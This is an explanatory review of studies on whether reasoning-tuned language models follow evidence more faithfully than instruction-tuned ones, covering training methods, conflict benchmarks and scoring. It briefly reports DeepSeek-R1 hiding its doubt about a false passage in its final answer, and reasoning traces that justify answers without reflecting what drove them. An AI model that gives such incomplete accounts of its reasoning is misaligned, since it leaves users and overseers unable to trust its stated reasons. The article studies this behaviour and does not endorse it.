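# Are reasoning-tuned language models more faithful to evidence than instruction-tuned models?

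## What is being compared, and what counts as faithful to evidence

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to behave as they want. This further training has two main kinds. Instruction-tuned models learn to follow instructions and answer directly, while reasoning-tuned models learn to write extended reasoning before they answer. This written reasoning is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and can run to many thousands of tokens.

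Reasoning-tuned models are far better than instruction-tuned models at mathematics and programming, but this does not mean they handle evidence better. People use both kinds of model to answer questions from documents, search results and images, and some of that material is wrong.

### Two ways to finish a base model

Developers call the product of the first phase a base model. It can continue a text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. The Olmo 3 family, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of what happens next because its developers published every stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe turning one base model, trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, into a Think version and an Instruct version. Both went through three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example responses. In preference tuning, it sees pairs of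 responses to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, each response is scored, and training uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

Their training differed mostly in the data the team used at those stages. Think's examples contained long reasoning traces. The team removed the traces for Instruct and filtered its chat preference pairs so that the better response was never much longer than the worse one. During reinforcement learning, the team capped the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's responses at about 8,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for Think.

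How reinforcement learning can produce reasoning in the first place is easiest to see in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its developers gave a base model problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and sampled 16 responses to each. A response earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning inside the required tags. The training algorithm then compared each response with the rest of its group:

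advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response therefore has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. Even so, responses grew longer, the model began to check its work and try alternatives, and its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

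That model, R1-Zero, was experimental. For the main R1 model, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning at the start of training, a later round of fine-tuning that included ordinary writing tasks, and a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. It also trained smaller models to imitate R1, a method called distillation that has produced many small reasoning-tuned models.

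Math and coding tasks usually come with a reliable problem statement and a checkable answer, so training on them gives a model a lot of practice at catching its own mistakes but very little at catching mistakes in the material it is given.

### Why the line has blurred

Even in the Olmo family, the two kinds of model are not cleanly separate. The base model's later training data already included instructions and reasoning traces. The team also started Olmo 3 Instruct from a checkpoint that Think's fine-tuning had taught to reason at length, and then trained it not to. They chose this starting point because it raised the average benchmark score of an intermediate 7-billion-parameter version from 44.5 to 47.8.

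Alibaba's Qwen3 models keep both behaviours in one set of weights. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers first trained their largest models to reason, then fine-tuned them on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. A flag in the prompt selects the behaviour. When thinking is off, the software can start the model's turn with an empty reasoning block, after which the model has learned to answer directly. The largest Qwen3 model scored 85.7% on the 2024 competition with thinking on and 40.1% with it off. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes another method, which is to take a weighted average of a reasoning model and an instruction-tuned one and then fine-tune the result.

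In models like these, reasoning is a thinking mode, which *HRBench* (2026) defines as a control parameter for the number of tokens a model may spend on reasoning before its final answer. The simplest version has two settings, on and off, but some of the strongest commercial models no longer have an off setting. Anthropic's documentation states that a request to disable thinking fails on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, though the smaller Haiku 5.5 accepts it except at the highest effort settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists reasoning efforts from "low" to "max", but OpenAI offers "none" on GPT-6.1 Terra. Of the 21 open models that *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested on images and other media, 13 have an official thinking mode and the other 8 only answer directly.

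Switching thinking off does not turn a reasoning-tuned model into an instruction-tuned one. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) counted words typical of reflection in direct answers to a standard set of mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without thinking, produced 113 of them, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode, produced none. The method used to switch thinking off can also affect accuracy. Several models in *S1Arena-MM* were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video when the researchers kept the thinking prompt and left the thought empty than when they used the official off setting.

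An experiment on "reasoning models" may vary the training, the setting, or both. The most informative comparisons use matched pairs of models or modes that share a family, a size and as much training as possible.

### Where conflicting evidence comes from

Many experiments on how models use evidence imitate retrieval-augmented generation, a common way of using language models. A program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds the best matches to the prompt, and the model then writes its answer. This lets the model use information that is newer or more specialised than its training data, but it also makes the model depend on the search results. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* that these results may be outdated, noisy or deliberately manipulated. Their benchmark, like many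 others, skips the search and gives every model the same passages, so that a wrong answer can be attributed to the model rather than the search engine.

An evidence conflict is a case in which two sources available to the model support different answers. Six kinds of source come up in the experiments:

- Parametric memory: what the model learned in training and can recall without a document. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, give the example of a model whose memory has Andy Jassy as head of Amazon Web Services, when a newer document names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024.
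- Supplied documents, which can contradict the model's memory and also each other. One study that Liu and Roth review found that a quarter of unambiguous factual questions, put to Google, brought back conflicting evidence.
- Structured data such as tables and knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of two things and the relation between them, for example (Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City).
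- The user's assertions. A user may slip a guess into the question, or object to an answer that was right.
- Images, when the accompanying text describes something that is not in the picture.
- The model's own reasoning trace, when an early conclusion in it clashes with evidence that arrives later.

No fixed ranking of these sources is right in every case. In the Amazon example the document is right and the model's memory is out of date, but when a web page is forged, the memory is the better source. A model may also have a source preference, meaning that it tends to rely on one kind of source whether or not that source is right. It will then score very well on any test where that kind of source happens to be correct.

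### Four things called faithfulness

Researchers use "faithful" to mean several different things. An invented example helps distinguish them. Suppose a novelist named Clara Venn was born in Leeds, and a model gives that answer without seeing any document. A user then gives the model a web page that wrongly says she was born in Bristol, and asks where she was born.

One achievement is context-following, which means giving the answer that the supplied document supports, whether or not it is true. Here that answer is Bristol. Another is giving the true answer, which is Leeds. A third is resisting irrelevant or misleading text, tested by whether adding the page makes the model's answer worse. The fourth is truthfully reporting what drove the model's choice, which concerns its explanation rather than its answer.

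| The model's answer and stated reason | Follows the page | True | Resists the page | Reports what drove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bristol, because the page gives Bristol" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "Bristol, as I remember from her biography" | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Leeds; the page has Bristol, but that conflicts with what I know" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column assumes that the page caused the two Bristol answers and that memory caused the Leeds one. Nobody can tell this from the model's words, so experimenters add or remove a cue and see whether the answer changes. They then look for any mention of the cue in the trace.

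Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, say that many researchers confuse faithfulness to the input with faithfulness of the reasoning. This matters because the same class of model can do better on one measure and worse on another. In the studies they review, reasoning-tuned models report what drove their answers more faithfully than other models do, though far from perfectly. But several of the survey's sources find that these models state more falsehoods on simple factual questions. Liu and Roth similarly distinguish factual hallucination, where the output contradicts the real world, from contextual hallucination, where it contradicts the supplied text. Answering "Bristol" is a factual hallucination, and answering "Leeds" could be called a contextual one.

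A workable general standard of faithfulness to evidence has to account for what the user asked. Under such a standard, a faithful answer is the one supported by the evidence the user designated or, if they designated none, by the more reliable evidence, even when other signals conflict with it. If the user asks, "According to this page, where was Venn born?", the page is the designated evidence, so the correct answer is Bristol, as the page says. If the user just wants to know where Venn was born, and a birth certificate disagrees with an anonymous web page, the answer should follow the certificate.

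Deciding which evidence is more reliable is the hard part. Benchmarks usually settle this by altering one source and counting the unaltered one as correct. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, replaced correct answers with plausible wrong ones and had a language model write encyclopedia-style passages to match. When neither source carries a date, an author or any other mark of quality, a model has little besides its own memory to judge them by, so the test partly measures what the model already knows.

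### How the experiments keep score

Exact match, the strictest common measure, is the share of questions for which the model gives exactly the correct answer or set of answers. If a question has three correct answers and the model gives only two, the model scores zero on that question.

F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that the model gave:

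F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model with two of the three correct answers has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its F1 is 0.8. This partial credit seems fair when a question has several correct answers, but when two sources conflict, it favors listing both answers over picking one at random. If the model answers the question about Venn with "Leeds, Bristol", half its answers are correct, so its precision is 0.5. It has found the only correct answer, so its recall is 1. Its F1 is then 0.67 and its exact match is 0. Over many such questions, a model that always lists both candidates would average 67% on F1, while a model that picks one at random would average 50%. Zhao and colleagues print one case in which GPT-4o gave both the right city and the wrong one.

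When a model's sources disagree, listing both answers may be the most helpful reply, if the model points out the disagreement. Neither F1 nor exact match can distinguish such a reply from a failure to notice the disagreement. A gap between a model's F1 and exact match scores often indicates hedging.

Two further measures are absolute accuracy and the drop from a clean baseline. Absolute accuracy is how often the model is right when the evidence conflicts. The drop is how much worse it does than on the same questions without the conflict. A small drop can reflect a low baseline rather than robustness. When Zhao and colleagues added misleading passages to simple questions, the F1 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, fell by only 3.9 points, from 67.3 to 63.4, while GPT-4o's fell by 18.0 points, from 88.4 to 70.4. But GPT-4o still scored higher with the misleading passages than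 the small model did without them, and the researchers attributed the small model's smaller drop largely to its weak baseline. Drops can be reported in points or relative to the baseline, so GPT-4o's 18-point drop is also a relative drop of 20%.

### Two rival expectations

It is reasonable to expect reasoning to help. A model must detect a conflict before it can resolve it, and a model that answers at once may simply repeat the most prominent candidate. A reasoning trace gives it room to compare the two candidates, assess which source is more likely to be right and revise its initial answer. These steps resemble the checking and trying of alternatives that emerged in R1-Zero. Wang and colleagues say recent work has not borne out the broader expectation, which they call intuitive, that thinking ability should carry over into trustworthiness in general.

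The opposite expectation is that reasoning helps a model build a case for whatever text it was given. A long passage supplies more material for an argument than a bare table entry does, and a model that has learned to argue its way to an answer may end up with the wrong one. This happened in the case where GPT-4o had listed both cities. When told to reason step by step, the model pointed out the conflict but called the passage more reliable because it was more detailed, and gave only the wrong city. Some studies in the survey by Wang and colleagues go further and suggest that the trace can be a plausible justification for an answer already fixed.

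Experimenters can tell the two expectations apart by running mirrored conditions, with one source wrong in the first and the other wrong in the second. Reasoning should help in both conditions if it improves judgement, but if it mainly produces arguments for the richer text, it should help when that text is right and hurt when it is wrong.

A third possibility is that reasoning leaves faithfulness about the same. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how far a source would sway three Claude models and Qwen3 32B, with thinking on and off in the same weights. The models responded to whether the source's methodology sounded plausible, but in both modes impossible statistics swayed them almost exactly as much as valid ones. Thinking made Claude Haiku 4.5 harder to sway, but this was true for every version of the source alike, which looks more like general scepticism than better judgement.

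## When a document contradicts what the model remembers

In the simplest evidence conflict, one document contradicts a model's parametric memory, which is what it learned in training. Comparing DeepSeek's reasoning-tuned R1 with its instruction-tuned V3 is a fairly direct test of whether reasoning training changes which of the two a model follows, because DeepSeek built both models on the same 671-billion-parameter base.

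### R1 and V3 on the same passages

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave the two models 100 questions from a standard set of real Google searches, each with a passage. The passage was either the correct one from the original dataset, a false one that GPT-4o-mini had written to support a wrong answer, or an irrelevant one. For correct and false passages, the researchers counted a response as a match if it contained the passage's answer. For irrelevant passages, they counted how often the model declined to answer.

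| Passage | What the score counts | V3 | R1 | Average length of R1's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gives the passage's answer | 69% | 70% | 199 tokens |
| False | Gives the passage's answer | 78% | 78% | 219 tokens |
| Irrelevant | Declines to answer | 93% | 94% | 1,311 tokens |

The models never differed by more than one question in 100. With so few questions, the margin of error on a score of 78% is about 8 points either way, so the test can't rule out a modest difference. Both models gave the passage's answer more often when it was false than when it was correct, perhaps because GPT-4o-mini's invented answers were worded more plainly than the answers in the original sources.

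R1's reasoning was only about 10% longer when the passage gave a false answer than when it gave the correct one, but more than six times as long when the passage was irrelevant and gave no answer.

Even so, R1 could detect a false passage. In one test, the question was where in Norway you cross the Arctic Circle, and the passage falsely put the crossing at Oslo. R1's trace placed the circle at about 66°33′ north and Oslo at about 59°55′, noted that the passage might contain an error, and suggested that the real crossing was near the Saltfjellet mountains. The trace then concluded that the answer had to follow the passage, and R1's final answer was just "Oslo", with no mention of the doubt.

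Marjanović and colleagues also contradicted R1's memory with examples instead of a statement. They showed it 32 snippets from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, with some of the labels swapped. They then had R1 label a new snippet without instructions, so it had to infer the task from the examples.

| Share of examples with the wrong label | R1's accuracy on the true label | Average length of its reasoning |
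|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 tokens |
| 25% | 94% | 769 tokens |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 tokens |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 tokens |
| 100% | 6% | 1,184 tokens |

When every label was wrong, R1 adopted the reversed scheme almost completely. Its reasoning was longest when 75% of the labels contradicted the ordinary meaning of the words and the rest fitted it. In one of these traces, R1 concluded that the label depended on whether the snippet contained an even number of the letter "e". R1 can therefore follow labels that contradict what it remembers, but V3 did not take this test, so we can't tell whether it would do so more or less readily.

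### The instruction decides what counts as right

The answer "Oslo" follows the passage but is factually wrong, so whether it counts as a success depends on the prompt. Here the prompt labelled the passage "Knowledge", which suggests that the answer should be based on the passage.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) measured how much the prompt's instruction affects whether models repeat a document's errors. Five instruction-tuned models answered 100 factual questions, each with a one-sentence document stating a wrong answer. When told to use only the document, all five gave the false answer every time. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer to 6% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash to 12%, Llama 4 Maverick to 51% and DeepSeek V3 to 71%. A benchmark that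 used only the first prompt would have found no difference between these models.

The strength of the memory also matters. In another part of the study, each model first answered a question on its own and then saw a document that contradicted its answer. Claude switched to the document's answer for 95% of questions about obscure subjects but only 72% of those about famous ones (measured by Wikipedia page views). When Claude saw the document before answering, it followed the document about 99% of the time, regardless of the subject's fame.

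However, instructions do not fully control whether a model uses a document or its memory. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and then showed it passages, which it followed too much. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and only 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. When they told it to use only the passage, it followed the passage too little. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible contradictory passages than with ones that matched its memory.

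The conflict can also affect grading. Many studies use a language model to mark answers, and Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes marked down answers for matching a passage that was false. One passage recommended treating toothache with sandpaper and motor oil. The answer repeated this advice, as the task required, and GPT-4o marked it wrong.

### What instruction tuning already changes

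Instruction tuning itself changes how a model treats false statements, so an instruction-tuned model is not a neutral baseline. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three small base models with their instruction-tuned versions on several hundred facts, such as the sport that Lionel Messi plays. They contradicted each fact in two ways. The terse version was a single sentence stating that Messi plays basketball. The coherent version added supporting detail, such as a claim that he was drafted into the NBA.

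| Model family | Terse: base | Terse: instruction-tuned | Coherent: base | Coherent: instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% | 26% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 65% | 22% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87% | 37% | 100% | 99% |

The percentages are how often each model followed the false statement. Instruction tuning made all three models much more resistant to the bare falsehood, but they still followed the coherent one 88% to 99% of the time. How often such a model follows a falsehood therefore depends on how the falsehood is worded. The coherent version was also longer and repeated the claim, which may explain part of its effect. Sun and colleagues found that, when the task was to rely on the passage, repeating it helped at least as much as adding an explanation.

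The false passages given to R1 and V3 were coherent, and even quite sceptical models tend to follow coherent passages. Reasoning training might matter more when the falsehood is terse, but Thoughtology did not test any terse falsehoods.

Pandere and colleagues also ranked the models' attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another, by their influence on whether a model followed its memory or the prompt. In each family, eight or nine of the ten most influential heads were the same before and after instruction tuning. Disabling the five heads that most favoured the prompt made the base models follow it 31 to 83 points less often, while disabling random heads in the later layers had almost no effect. Instruction tuning had changed the balance within an existing mechanism rather than building a new one. The study had no reasoning-tuned models, so it doesn't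 show whether reasoning training acts on the same heads.

### Eight models, with thinking on and off

A second study by Jeripity Venkata, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), has closer controls. It tested eight models or modes on 200 questions, half about very famous subjects and half about very obscure ones. GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 reasoned only because the prompt told them to. R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used their built-in thinking, and Gemini and Claude also ran with it off.

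Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, even with thinking off, so the results compare built-in thinking with ordinary written reasoning rather than with immediate answers.

The models saw each question with a false document in three situations. In the first, the prompt told them to use only the document, and they followed it 95% to 99% of the time and never gave the true answer instead. In the second, the conversation began with the model's own earlier answer, and the user then presented the document. In the third, the prompt told the models to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

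Claude often followed the document even when instructed to answer from its own knowledge, and it stated high confidence in those answers. Some of these failures may have occurred because the model didn't know the correct answer. On famous subjects, 46% of the answers that followed the document despite this instruction were to questions the model had got wrong without any document.

Built-in thinking made little difference to how often models followed the document. The table shows how many document-following answers the study examined, out of about 600 responses per model or mode. It also shows the share of responses that matched neither the document nor the truth for obscure subjects in the conversational version. Many of these responses were hedges.

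| Pair | Document-following answers: without / with built-in thinking | Neither answer: without / with built-in thinking |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 259 / 251 | 40% / 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 286 / 298 | 51% / 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 284 / 262 | 46% / 48% |

Every model complied with the document-only prompt, which produced about a third of the 600 responses, so any effect of thinking can only appear in the other 400. Even there, the largest difference is 22 answers.

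The study mainly examined the models' reasoning. In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers to the same question in the conversational version and under the own-knowledge instruction, following the document in one and giving the true answer in the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" from the reasoning and used a text-comparison program to score how similar the two passages of reasoning were, with 1 as the maximum. The average was 0.784 when the answers were opposite and 0.817 when they were the same. Reasoning on unrelated questions scored 0.140.

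In one of these cases, the false document described Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Both times, Claude recalled that Seki was a Japanese astronomer who had co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. It rejected the document's answer one time, but the other time it supposed there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician and accepted the answer.

This suggests that most of the written reasoning shows what the model knows but doesn't determine its answer. However, the similarity score depends mainly on a text's topic, so one decisive sentence at the end of a long paragraph would barely change it. The samples for individual models are also tiny, with 3 cases from R1 and 7 from Claude with thinking on. Across the three reasoning models, the thinking varied more with the decision than the explanation shown to the user did (similarity scores of 0.709 and 0.787), but most of that difference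 came from Gemini.

### Outdated memories and false documents

In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) tested models both when their memory was out of date and when the document was false. They gave the models true passages about facts that had changed in 2025, such as an athlete's team, and false passages about facts that never change, such as a birthplace. They instructed the models to evaluate each passage critically and decide whether to use it or their memory. A model with good judgement should accept the true passages and reject the false ones.

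| Reasoning-tuned model | Gave the false passage's answer (stable facts) | Gave the true passage's answer (changed facts) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 94.0% | 83.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 91.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2% | 80.5% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 76.4% | 68.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.8% | 63.7% |

The models that accepted the most false passages also accepted the most true ones. The models differed mainly in how much they favored the document over their own memory, and much less in how well they could tell good documents from bad. OpenAI's two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, resisted false passages best but were also the most likely to miss a genuine update.

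The traces help explain this. When Qwen3-8B was given false passages about stable facts, only 17% of its traces mentioned a conflict, although Wallat and colleagues had picked the questions so that the model could answer half of them from memory. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figure was 42%. Of that model's traces, 79% discussed whether the fact could change, but just 3.5% used that to settle the conflict.

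The researchers then gave the models the current date and their knowledge cutoff, and told them to consider whether the answer changes over time. GPT-OSS-20B's score on changed facts rose from 51.5% to 71.6%, but it also accepted slightly more false passages about stable facts, so it mostly became more likely to accept any passage. GPT-OSS-120B did better, gaining about 11 points on changed facts without accepting false passages more often.

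Wallat and colleagues also tested two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B. Neither forms a matched pair with any of the reasoning models, so the study cannot isolate the effect of reasoning training.

### Does reasoning training strengthen memory?

Reasoning could make a model less faithful to documents by improving its recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not recall when answering directly. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) found that reasoning models retrieved stored knowledge better than instruction-tuned ones, especially when retrieval took several steps. Better recall should help a model reject false documents, but it may also make the model more likely to resist a correct document when its memory is wrong.

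*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) tested models on mathematics problems and puzzles with unusual conditions. Reasoning models often replaced those conditions with the ones in a better-known version of the problem.

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) reports a related weakness that is not specific to reasoning models. In one example, models had to suppose that heavy rain makes deserts expand, then say whether heavy rain would promote cactus growth. The right answer combines the false premise with the remembered fact that cacti grow in deserts. GPT-4o answering directly, GPT-4o reasoning step by step and GPT-5 with thinking all scored close to 50%, no better than guessing. R1 did not have this trouble with false passages, where it could take the answer straight from the text.

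Two experiments come closer to isolating the effect of training. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions and replaced their names, dates and numbers with invented ones. A model that relied only on the text would do equally well on both versions. The matched 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, Think and Instruct, both did worse on the invented version, by almost the same amount. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed with the text, Think lost 8.1 points and Instruct lost 7.8.

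Think and Instruct diverged on questions that the text did not answer, where the correct response was to decline. With invented material, Think's score on these questions fell by 5.5 points and Instruct's rose by 4.2. The people and places in these texts do not exist, so the texts do not contradict anything the models remember. The result shows how much the models depend on familiar material, and on that measure Think, the reasoning-tuned model, was worse only at recognising that an answer was missing.

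In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and trained several versions of it in different ways to answer questions about scientific papers. They then edited each test paper so that it supported a different answer. Their main measure, evidence bypass, is the share of initially correct answers that a model kept after the edit.

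| Training | Accuracy on original papers | Accuracy on edited papers | Kept the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Imitating answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% |
| Imitating reasoning and answers | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own responses and learns from a stronger teacher's predictions at each step. Each successive method in the table made the model more accurate on the original papers and less responsive to the edits. The drop in responsiveness after on-policy distillation was greatest where the base model had already favoured the original answer before seeing any document, so training may have strengthened the model's memory or its reliance on that memory.

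Training the model to imitate a teacher's reasoning made it keep its old answers about 6 points more often than training it to imitate the answers alone. However, the teacher was an instruction-tuned model, so the experiment tests imitation of ordinary step-by-step reasoning, not the large-scale reinforcement learning behind R1.

The training documents also contributed to the problem because ordinary training gives the model a single document with each question, so a model that repeats a remembered answer can score as well as one that reads the document. Xu and colleagues modified on-policy distillation by pairing each question with two documents that supported different answers. The model then kept 25.9% of its old answers, down from 35.8%, while its accuracy on the original papers dropped by only half a point.

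## When a text and a knowledge graph disagree

A model can resolve a conflict between a document and its own memory by always following the document, but that rule doesn't help when two supplied sources contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues studied such conflicts with ConflictQA, a benchmark published in April 2026 in which text passages and knowledge-graph triples support different answers to the same question.

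### How ConflictQA creates a conflict

The questions come from two existing collections whose answers are in a knowledge graph. For each question, the researchers searched the graph for chains of triples leading from the thing named in the question to the correct answer. Three people checked every chain, and the researchers kept only those that all three judged valid. For the question "What is the birthplace of the director of the movie Roma?", one chain led from the film to the neighbourhood where it was shot and from there to Mexico City. That chain reaches the correct answer but is not valid evidence, because where a film was shot does not show where its director was born.

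The true passages are the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles about the correct answers. GPT-4o checked whether each summary contained the facts in the triples, and lightly rewrote any that did not. For the false evidence, GPT-4o proposed as many plausible wrong answers as there were right ones. The researchers swapped these into the triples, and GPT-4o wrote Wikipedia-style passages to match the altered triples.

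The benchmark has 802 single-source questions, which a model can answer from either the text or the graph's triples alone, and 430 two-source questions, which require both. One of the two-source questions asks in which city the 2018 Golden Lion winner was filmed, and only the graph records which film won.

Every question appears in two conditions, one with true text and false triples, and the other with false text and true triples. For single-source questions, both conditions have about two triples and 330 to 390 tokens of text. The conditions are less balanced for two-source questions. When the text is false, the model receives about 50 tokens of true background, more than 450 tokens of false passages, and two or three triples that contain the correct answer.

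In the prompt, the researchers warned the models that the evidence "may contain conflicting or inconsistent information" and asked for the answer directly. They gave each model every question twice, once with the text first and once with the triples first, and averaged the results.

### Three reasoning models against nine general ones

Zhao and colleagues tested nine models they call general, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.1, and three reasoning models: Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking on, and OpenAI's o3-mini. They concluded that the reasoning models did better in most conflicts, but not all. The group averages support this, but much of the advantage arises because the smallest general models did poorly.

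| Average exact match | All nine general models | General models without the three smallest open ones | Three reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-source, false triples | 26.0% | 32.2% | 34.6% |
| Single-source, false text | 46.4% | 46.1% | 47.1% |
| Two-source, false triples | 24.2% | 31.0% | 36.5% |
| Two-source, false text | 40.3% | 42.6% | 44.1% |

Without the three smallest open models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, the reasoning models' lead with false triples shrinks from 8.7 points to 2.4 on single-source questions and from 12.3 to 5.5 on two-source ones. With false text, general models score highest. DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking leads on single-source questions (53.4%) and GPT-5.1 leads on two-source questions (55.6%).

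Such differences are hard to attribute to reasoning. On single-source questions with false triples, Qwen3-8B scored 7.6% and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking scored 32.6%, but the second model has almost four times as many parameters. Qwen3-8B can also answer with or without thinking, and Zhao and colleagues do not state which mode they used. It is also unclear whether GPT-5.1 used reasoning, but it probably did not, because OpenAI's guide to that model gives "none" as its default reasoning effort.

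The researchers also reported that false triples damage general models more than false text does, and that the reverse is true for reasoning models. This contrast appears only on two-source questions. On single-source questions, false triples lowered exact match more than false text did for all 12 models. On two-source questions, false text caused the larger relative drop for all three reasoning models, but also for five of the nine general models, or seven of the nine if the drops are measured in points.

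The two-source conditions also start from different baselines. Without any conflict, GPT-4o scored 80.0% when the triples contained the answer and 55.4% when the text did, and the other models show the same pattern. False text could therefore lower accuracy by more percentage points than false triples could.

### DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking off and on

DeepSeek-V3.2 provides the only matched pair in the study. According to the developers' report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a single final model supports both modes. DeepSeek first trained specialist models from the same base for areas such as mathematics, programming and search. It used these specialists to generate training examples, with different models for each mode, and then trained the final model further with reinforcement learning.

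The two modes therefore share a family, a size and most of their training. But they learned from different examples, and the non-thinking mode had also been through heavy reinforcement learning, so it is not an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

| Exact match | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Single-source, no conflict | 86.41% | 79.30% |
| Single-source, false triples | 30.30% | 33.23% |
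| Single-source, false text | 53.43% | 40.15% |
| Two-source, no conflict, answer in the text | 52.79% | 54.88% |
| Two-source, false triples | 26.74% | 36.98% |
| Two-source, no conflict, answer in the triples | 74.19% | 81.86% |
| Two-source, false text | 51.86% | 39.30% |

On two-source questions whose answer is in the triples, the model scores 7.7 points higher with thinking than without it when the sources don't conflict. With thinking, it scores 12.6 points lower when the researchers add false text, but 10.2 points higher with false triples. Someone who tested only one of these conditions could conclude that thinking makes the model much more faithful to evidence or much less so, depending on the condition.

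### Separating judgement from source preference

Two simple calculations help to interpret the mirrored conditions. The average of the two scores measures judgement, meaning how well the model picks the right source whichever one that is. The gap between them measures source preference:

judgement = (score with false triples + score with false text) / 2

source preference = score with false text − score with false triples

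A positive source preference means the model favours triples. Suppose a model reads both sources without error but always answers from the triples. It scores 0% when they are false and 100% when they are true, so its judgement is 50% and its source preference is 100 points. A model that picks a source at random also has a judgement of 50%, but no source preference. Only a model that can tell which source is right will average more than 50%.

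Single-source questions suit this calculation best because both conditions have the same conflict-free baseline. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the results are:

| Single-source questions | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement, by exact match | 41.9% | 36.7% |
| Judgement, by F1 | 55.1% | 58.7% |
| Preference for triples, by exact match | 23.1 points | 6.9 points |
| Preference for triples, by F1 | 23.0 points | 8.1 points |

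Thinking greatly reduced the model's preference for triples on both measures. Its effect on how well the model chose between the text and the triples is much less clear, because that score fell 5 points by exact match but rose almost 4 by F1.

The two measures probably disagree because the thinking mode more often listed both answers. ConflictQA has as many wrong answers as right ones, so a model that lists them all gets an F1 of 0.67 and an exact match of 0 on any question. If every partly correct response was a list of this kind, the gap between the two scores gives a rough estimate of how often the model hedged:

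| Estimated share of responses, single-source questions | False triples: thinking off / on | False text: thinking off / on |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right answer | 30% / 33% | 53% / 40% |
| Both answers | 20% / 32% | 20% / 34% |
| Only a wrong answer | 50% / 35% | 27% / 26% |

On this estimate, thinking made the model much less likely to give only the wrong answer when the triples were false, but no more likely to do so when the text was false. When the text was false, the thinking mode lost exact matches mainly because it added the wrong answer to the right one. The estimate ignores other partly correct responses, such as those that leave out one of several right answers, but these seem to be rarer. Without a conflict, F1 and exact match differed by only 4 or 5 points, compared with 21 to 23 points for the thinking mode when the sources disagreed.

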